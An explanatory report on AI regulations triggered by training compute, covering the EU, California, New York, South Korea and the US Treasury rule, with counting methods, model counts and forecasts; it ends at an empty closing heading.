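# AI obligations triggered by training compute: what was in force worldwide at the end of 2025

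## Training-compute triggers and what "in force" meant on 31 December 2025

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Totals for large models are written as powers of ten; 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in a legal text, above which a legal consequence follows, typically a set of duties for the company that developed the model.

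Five regimes with training-compute triggers existed at the end of 2025. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology has several thresholds, the lowest at 10^23. The five regimes differ considerably in what they require and in whether anyone had to comply with them yet on 31 December 2025. A count of the world's compute thresholds therefore depends on whether it includes rules that did not yet bind anyone.

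### Why legislators count operations

A law about dangerous AI models has to specify which models it covers. The obvious criterion is what a model can do, but a developer can test that only once the model exists, and the tests are poor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, noted the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

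Training compute is a proxy for the missing measurement. The justification comes from scaling laws, which show that as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the model's error on new data falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities also improve, but much less predictably, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will show a jump even if the underlying skill grew gradually. The article responds that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice. On either view, training compute gives legislators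 a rough marker of which models are likely to do more than earlier ones, but doesn't show what the extra abilities will be.

Compute thresholds appeal in large part because they are easy to administer. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider can verify it later. Training at this scale also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. California's legislature had these properties in mind. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether others can verify the answer.

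Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, partly because it can miss dangerous models. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms give language models the equivalent of twice the training compute about every nine months. If that rate held, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require a sixteenth as much in three years, roughly 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Many methods for doing so match the gain from a fivefold increase in training compute, and some from more than a twentyfold increase, while using far less computation. Specialised models can also be dangerous at small scale. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

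A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017; by the time the article appeared, more than 200 had. The article therefore recommends using a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, and having some way to update it. Bommasani and colleagues took much the same view, calling thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Legislators have followed the advice on updating to different degrees. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, and South Korea sets its threshold in a presidential decree, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

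### A total, not a speed

Commentary on these laws often confuses FLOP, the total number of operations, with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that comparison FLOP/s is the car's speed. The common spelling "FLOPs" adds to the confusion because the "s" can mark a plural or stand for "second".

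The English text of the South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the threshold at a cumulative 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". This is an error, because "per second" describes a rate, not a cumulative total. An annex to the same release gives the total without "per second", so the error is probably the translator's.

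President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, set one threshold of 10^26 total operations for training a model and another of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth as fast would take about 116 days. Both models would fall on the same side of the training threshold, because it doesn't depend on how long the training took. Misreading 10^26 as a speed would give a figure a million times higher than the order's actual threshold for clusters.

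What goes into the total (failed runs, later fine-tuning, synthetic data) is a separate question on which the laws differ.

### From the number to the duty

Most of these laws use a compute threshold to place a model in a legal category that carries obligations. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That presumption makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and other articles set out what its provider must do.

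The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two thresholds. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a short report when it releases the model. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has considerably more obligations, including publishing an account of how it handles catastrophic risk. A company can become a frontier developer before it has performed that many operations, because the definition covers anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" that much computing power.

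New York's RAISE Act also combined a compute threshold with a dollar threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while both states' bills were pending, contrasted this with California's draft at the time, which had no dollar threshold. In the text that New York's governor signed, the dollar threshold was a compute cost above $100 million; a 2026 amendment replaced it with revenue above $500 million.

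South Korea has the most demanding combination of conditions. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, reported that the safety duties apply only to a system that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's fundamental rights, so meeting the compute threshold alone does not trigger them.

The US investment rule puts the duty on the American investor rather than the Chinese company developing the model. When the model's training compute triggers the rule, the investor must notify the Treasury or stay out of the deal.

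### Enacted, applicable, enforceable

A law described as "in force" may be enacted, applicable or enforceable. It is enacted once the competent body has adopted it and any necessary signature is in place. It is applicable once the people it covers must comply, and enforceable once an authority can use powers and penalties against those who do not. These stages often begin at the same time, but in the EU they can be a year or more apart.

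In EU law, a regulation "enters into force" shortly after publication, but its parts may start to apply later. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Practitioners do not always observe this distinction. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients, gave 2 August 2025 as the date those rules entered into force.

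The version of the Act's timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, which predates the amendments of 2026, sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Chapter V, on general-purpose models, applies from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which contains the fines for providers of those models, applies only from the general date. The Commission's powers to investigate those providers also start on the general date, because they are in Chapter IX, where only an article on confidentiality applies earlier. So a provider that ignored Chapter V in the autumn of 2025 was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it for doing so. Under the transitional rule in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a provider whose model was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Legislators postponed other parts of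 the Act in 2026, but the amended text, in the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps both the date for Chapter V and the exception for fines.

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The statute names no starting date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026, the state's default date for an ordinary act. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* gives the same date. The Californian duties were therefore not yet in force on 31 December 2025.

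At the end of 2025, South Korea had enacted a compute trigger but had not yet set a legally binding threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, the National Assembly passed the law on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and its duties were to begin on 22 January 2026. The Act imposes safety duties on systems above a level of training compute, which it leaves to a presidential decree to set. The ministry published a draft decree in November 2025 that set the level at 10^26. On 24 December, the ministry said that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). By the end of the year, it had also promised to suspend fines for at least a year after the duties began. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026,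 one day before the duties began, according to *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It was due to take effect ninety days later, but the 2026 amendment moved the start to 1 January 2027. The US Treasury issued its investment rule in October 2024, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025. From that day, violations could bring civil and criminal penalties under an existing statute on economic emergencies.

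| Regime | Threshold | Second condition | Who is bound | Enacted | Applicable | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | None, for a general-purpose model | Providers of the model | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market, 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026; for models already on the market, 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Frontier developers | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026, with civil penalties for large frontier developers only |
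| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | As signed: compute cost above $100 million. As amended: revenue above $500 million | Large developers | December 2025 | As signed: March 2026. As amended: 1 January 2027 | Same dates |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP (only a draft at the end of 2025) | State-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on fundamental rights | AI businesses operating such systems | Act: 21 January 2025. Decree with the number: 21 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | Corrective orders from 22 January 2026; fines at least a year later |
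| US outbound investment rule | Notice: above 10^23 operations. Ban: above 10^25, or above 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | The developer has specified ties to China, including Hong Kong and Macau | US investors | October 2024 | 2 January 2025 | 2 January 2025 |

As of 31 December 2025, five enacted regimes had a training-compute trigger, or four counting only those whose numerical threshold was itself law. Two of them applied, the EU's and the US Treasury's, though the EU's applied only to newer models. Only the Treasury's was fully enforceable, and it binds investors. Under these five regimes, therefore, no AI developer could be fined by a regulator that day for breaching a duty triggered by its own model's training compute.

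The count also depends on the date. California raised the number of applicable regimes to three on 1 January 2026, and South Korea raised it to four on 22 January. Two writers may agree on every fact and still differ on whether five compute thresholds or two were "in force" at the end of 2025, because they use the term differently.

### Four kinds of duty, and a claim about them

Passing a threshold can trigger different kinds of obligation. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information, as when a food manufacturer has to print the ingredients on the packet. A notification duty requires it to inform an authority, as when a doctor has to report a case of salmonella to the health department, whether or not the public ever hears of it. A risk-management duty requires a company to look for hazards and reduce them, but the company largely chooses how to do this and how far to reduce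 them, much as a food factory writes a hygiene plan for its own production line and then has to follow it.

A substantive standard, such as the legal maximum for lead in baby food or a flat ban on an ingredient, removes that choice. A factory that exceeds the maximum has broken the law, no matter how good its hygiene plan was.

One provision can impose several kinds of obligation. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write its own frontier AI framework, publish it and comply with it. The duty to publish is a disclosure obligation, and the duty to comply is a risk management obligation.

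The claim to be tested is that compute thresholds survived mainly as transparency (meaning disclosure) and notification duties rather than as substantive safety standards. Some attempts did not survive, including the revoked executive order and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Versions of the claim are common, especially about California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt by Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, to move away from direct mandates and pursue similar goals through transparency and reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis available to legislators, calls the bill "very light-touch" and says it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Brookings'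 *What is California's AI safety law* likewise contrasts the disclosure California chose with controls or limits on capability.

Kim and Omaar (2025) make a more hostile version of this argument about the South Korean law. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a Korean-language report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, they class the law's compute threshold among process-centred reporting duties that they consider more likely to add paperwork than to make companies accountable.

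South Korean officials describe the same provisions very differently. On the day the law took effect, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that they considered the country the first to write safety obligations for frontier AI into law. The obligations are to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to submit the results to the ministry. Most of that is risk management, a category missing from the claim.

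## How training compute is counted and which models cross the thresholds

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from either the model's design or its chip usage. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both methods and let the developer choose. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding, and they are far more detailed than any of the five laws.

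### Two ways to estimate the total

For most large language models, the estimate from design comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

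A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or 6.3 × 10^24. That is well above the lowest US threshold of 10^23 but below the EU's 10^25. By the same formula, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the EU threshold but is 38% of the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and South Korea.

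Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses more compute (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (7.5 × 10^22 FLOP).

The formula fits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many large models instead consist of "experts", only a few of which process any one token. For these models, P should be the number of parameters used per token. If a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, its total is 3.6 × 10^24. Entering all 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

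The estimate from hardware multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is the product of the number of chips (N), the duration in seconds (L), the peak speed of one chip in operations per second (H), and the utilisation (U), which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, run at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

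| Threshold | Where it applies | Tokens needed, 70 billion parameters | Tokens needed, 405 billion parameters | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | US notice; EU guideline for calling a model general-purpose | 240 billion | 41 billion | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | US ban, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 2.4 trillion | 410 billion | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk; general US ban | 24 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 2.9 days |
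| 10^26 | California, New York, South Korea | 240 trillion | 41 trillion | 29 days |

The largest developers have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, the whole fleet would take about 41 hours to reach 10^26 operations, although OpenAI also uses it to run its products.

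The two methods can give different totals. To save memory, developers often have the chips repeat some operations instead of storing the results. A count of chip activity includes these repeats, unlike the 6PD formula, but the Commission lets providers leave them out. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to them may finish training sooner, but its total stays the same.

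The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That tolerance matters only close to the threshold. A provider's best estimate of 8 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, but the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

### What goes into the total

The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, a term the Commission interprets broadly. As a general rule, a provider must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more selective dataset), and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training rewards the better ones.

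Training compute also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded data counts too, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. A provider that creates a model by merging the weights (the trained parameters) of several others must add up the training compute of each.

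Providers may leave out the compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, and for experiments that informed staff but did not contribute directly to the model. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. The most consequential exclusion applies to distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another, usually larger, model. The compute used to train the imitated model does not count.

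These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, above which the Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose, the count includes only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, so it excludes the generation of synthetic data.

The other four regimes have much shorter counting rules. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act, as signed, counted the operations used in training. Under a separate test, a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. South Korea's threshold is a cumulative total, which suggests adding the stages of training together. The US Treasury gives its thresholds only as numbers of "computational operations".

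| Compute spent on | EU (10^25) | California | New York, as signed | South Korea | US investment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Not specified | Probably counts | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
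| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not specified | Separate test, based on cost | Not specified | Not specified |
| Modifying another company's model | Modifier becomes a provider above one-third of the original compute | Original run and changes both count | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

"Not specified" means the wording of the threshold leaves the point open. A regulator could still settle it in guidance, as the Commission did for the EU.

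The last row of the table matters to many companies, because far more adapt models than train them from scratch. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that does not know the original total and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is another general-purpose model.

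The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on a given amount of extra data takes more operations in a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications reach a third today and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not bring companies under the obligations. The rule applies only to anyone other than the original provider. When the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the extra compute to its total, even after release.

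California counts the original training run toward a modified model's total compute, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is probably a frontier model too. But the duties fall on developers that themselves use, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. On the natural reading, a company that adds a little training to another developer's model is therefore not bound by them.

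There is no obvious place to draw this line. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, considered the related question of when fine-tuning should count toward the threshold in President Biden's executive order. They found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommended a cut-off of 15%, which is less than half the European fraction.

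### Models above 10^25 and 10^26

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI models and their training compute. It has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, Saudi Aramco, xAI and Zhipu. The entries stop in mid-2025, so the total at the end of that year was at least 33. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

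Only two models on the list have a central estimate above 10^26. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, with fairly high confidence. It gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A summary Epoch published around mid-2026 adds xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. So by the end of 2025, at least two models, both from xAI, had passed 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 may have as well.

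These figures remain the minimum for 2026. Epoch's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but others may have been larger, because many developers publish too little for anyone to apply either formula. Epoch gives no number for eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It infers that they are above 10^25 FLOP from their performance and the companies' computing resources.

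Epoch estimated the training compute of some other models from their test scores. When it checked this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true total was 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate put the model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. The count of 33 is therefore good evidence that dozens of models are above the threshold, but weak evidence about any particular model near it.

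Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26. Some commentary says that no model has reached 10^26, which is out of date if it refers to any time after that release. Pistillo and Villalobos, for example, wrote that no known model crossed 10^26 and that around 20 crossed 10^25, which was correct as of 30 December 2024, the date of the Epoch data they used.

The most capable models are not always the ones with the most training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each main GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the main training run. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which it puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5, a flagship model of 2025, may therefore have been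 below 10^26 FLOP after pre-training. Reinforcement learning could still have taken it over that level, and under SB 53 that additional compute would count too.

### Forecasts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the total computing power available for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed projection of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with the projection given three times the weight. They assigned 40% of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028.

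They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to the largest models. In those years, each group of models received roughly eight to thirteen times as much compute as the group of models one-tenth their size. Finally, they varied the largest single run's share of compute, from 5% upwards, since a smaller share leaves room for more developers at the top.

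| Threshold | Identified by April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, starting from investment in the largest training run. Its median projection was about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between the last two dates would give about 120 at the end of 2028, above Kumar and Manning's median but within their interval.

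Epoch had identified two or three models above 10^26, well short of the 10 it projected. Incomplete disclosure and the list's early end probably explain part of the gap. But both forecasts extrapolate from years in which developers kept increasing the compute used in the largest training runs, and GPT-5 is a sign that this pattern may have weakened. Kumar and Manning's forecast covers two more years, and the counts so far neither confirm nor refute it.

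Their numbers are also not a forecast of how many models the law will cover. Some models will be available only in China, and the EU's rules do not yet bind those that were on the market before August 2025. But companies that heavily modify existing models could add to the total. Epoch's projections have a similar limit, because they count a base model and its later variants as one model.

### Staying below the threshold

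Developers supply all the estimates that trigger these duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States under the 2023 executive order and the UK all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. This weakness is tolerable for models far above the threshold. xAI would have to understate Grok-3's total by more than three-quarters to bring it under 10^26, and even a rough outside estimate like Epoch's would make that hard to sustain. Outside estimates are too imprecise to challenge a developer's figure when a model is near the threshold.

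Cloud companies could provide a better check. Their billing records contain the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, which is everything in the hardware formula except utilisation. Ansari rates this method as deployable now, but one cloud company's records don't show what a customer did at another, or in its own data centre. Counters built into the chips would record computing in all of these places. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough.

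Distillation is a legal way to stay below the threshold. Suppose a company uses a 405-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the new data, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's rules count both amounts, for a total of about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the EU threshold, even though the smaller model was trained partly on the output of a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

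Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the count to reflect the saving, which they estimate at up to tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. With the full adjustment, the smaller model in this example would be far above 10^25. They suggest a similar correction for model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model and then enlarges it instead of starting again, and estimate the saving there at between 20% and 76%. Such a wide range would be difficult to write into law, and they acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes. New York's original test avoided the problem because it depended only on whether a model came from a frontier model and on the cost of the compute.

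In the EU, a company gains little by splitting training into several runs, because the Commission adds the runs together. Splitting the training between unrelated companies can keep both of them clear of the compute tests. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and an unrelated company continues the training with 2.9 × 10^24. The total of 1.19 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second used less than a third of the original compute. On the compute tests alone, neither has the duties for a model with systemic risk. The Commission can address both this and distillation by designating a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

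Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, but regulators have limited staff, so the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

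Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a model could fall outside the rules within a year or so of entering them, without having become any safer.

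The hardest objection to answer is that inference compute, the compute used when people run a model, can substitute for training compute. A model can produce better answers if it reasons longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. They think even larger reductions in training compute are possible in mathematics and coding, with much more compute per answer.

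All five regimes set their thresholds in training operations, so none of this extra computation counts toward them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore proposes keeping training thresholds only as a first filter. Cost limits the problem somewhat, because a company is unlikely to spend a thousand times more on every answer it gives to millions of users. But someone who needs a single answer, such as a way into a particular computer network, may be willing to pay that much.

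Pistillo and Villalobos recommend including inference compute in the thresholds. However, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use for training, but not how much its customers will later use per question. A law would have to assume an amount, and that assumption could determine which models it covered. Ansari would instead regulate models at the point of use, and assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what they do there. Companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them. But none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and those that depend on a cloud platform are much less effective when people can download a model and run it on their own machines.

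## European Union: how a model is classified at 10^25 operations

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the EU's systemic-risk category if it has those capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model can therefore enter the category without passing 10^25 FLOP.

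Because the threshold is a fixed number while the definition changes as the most advanced models improve, some models will meet only one of the two tests. Much of the procedure in Article 52 deals with these models.

### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers normally learn this before they reach the threshold, because companies reserve chips well before they train a large model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 operations. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep tracking its compute, even after release, since further training may take the model over the threshold.

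A two-week deadline that started only when training passed 10^25 operations would often come too late. The 100,000-chip cluster in the previous section's example passes 10^25 in about three days. Two weeks later, it would have performed nearly 6 × 10^25 operations, and training might well be over.

The notification is short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25, for example) and explains how the provider arrived at it. The provider doesn't have to show at this stage that the model is safe. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model anyway and, now that its fining powers apply, fine the provider. Failing to notify doesn't delay the provider's duties, which date from when the model met the threshold.

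A very efficient model might match the most advanced ones with less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and on the wording of Article 51 it would already have high-impact capabilities. But under the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when the provider modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of its original compute. The provider of the efficient model therefore doesn't have to report it, and the Commission has to find the model itself.

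### Arguing against the classification

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. The most natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises including technical details, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will be able to use. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold.

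A provider may also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. Under the guidelines, the provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards are part of how the provider complies with its duties.

The first argument should become easier to make if the threshold stays where it is. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about fifty times the threshold. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations may be well behind the most advanced ones, and its provider could probably show that with ordinary benchmarks. The Act treats successful arguments as exceptions, but they could become fairly common with a fixed threshold and a definition that depends on the most advanced models.

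A provider that submits arguments against the classification is still bound by its duties from the moment the model meets the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only on the day the provider learns of the decision, so a provider that ignored the duties while waiting would still have been in breach.

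Even after acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision or designate the model on other grounds.

### Designation without a compute figure

The Commission can also classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (software built around a model that lets it do more). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts set up under the Act.

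The Commission must consider seven criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If the compute figure is missing, the Commission can instead use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. The fifth criterion covers benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. The last two are the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users.

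The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach is only one of the seven criteria, so a model that passes this threshold does not automatically become a systemic-risk model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since published an external study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

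If the Commission designates a model on these criteria, the provider has the additional duties from the day it learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model in this way. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which looks ahead to August 2026, describes a year of receiving information from providers and discussing their risk practices with them. It mentions no designations, but this is only weak evidence that there were none.

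### Changing the threshold

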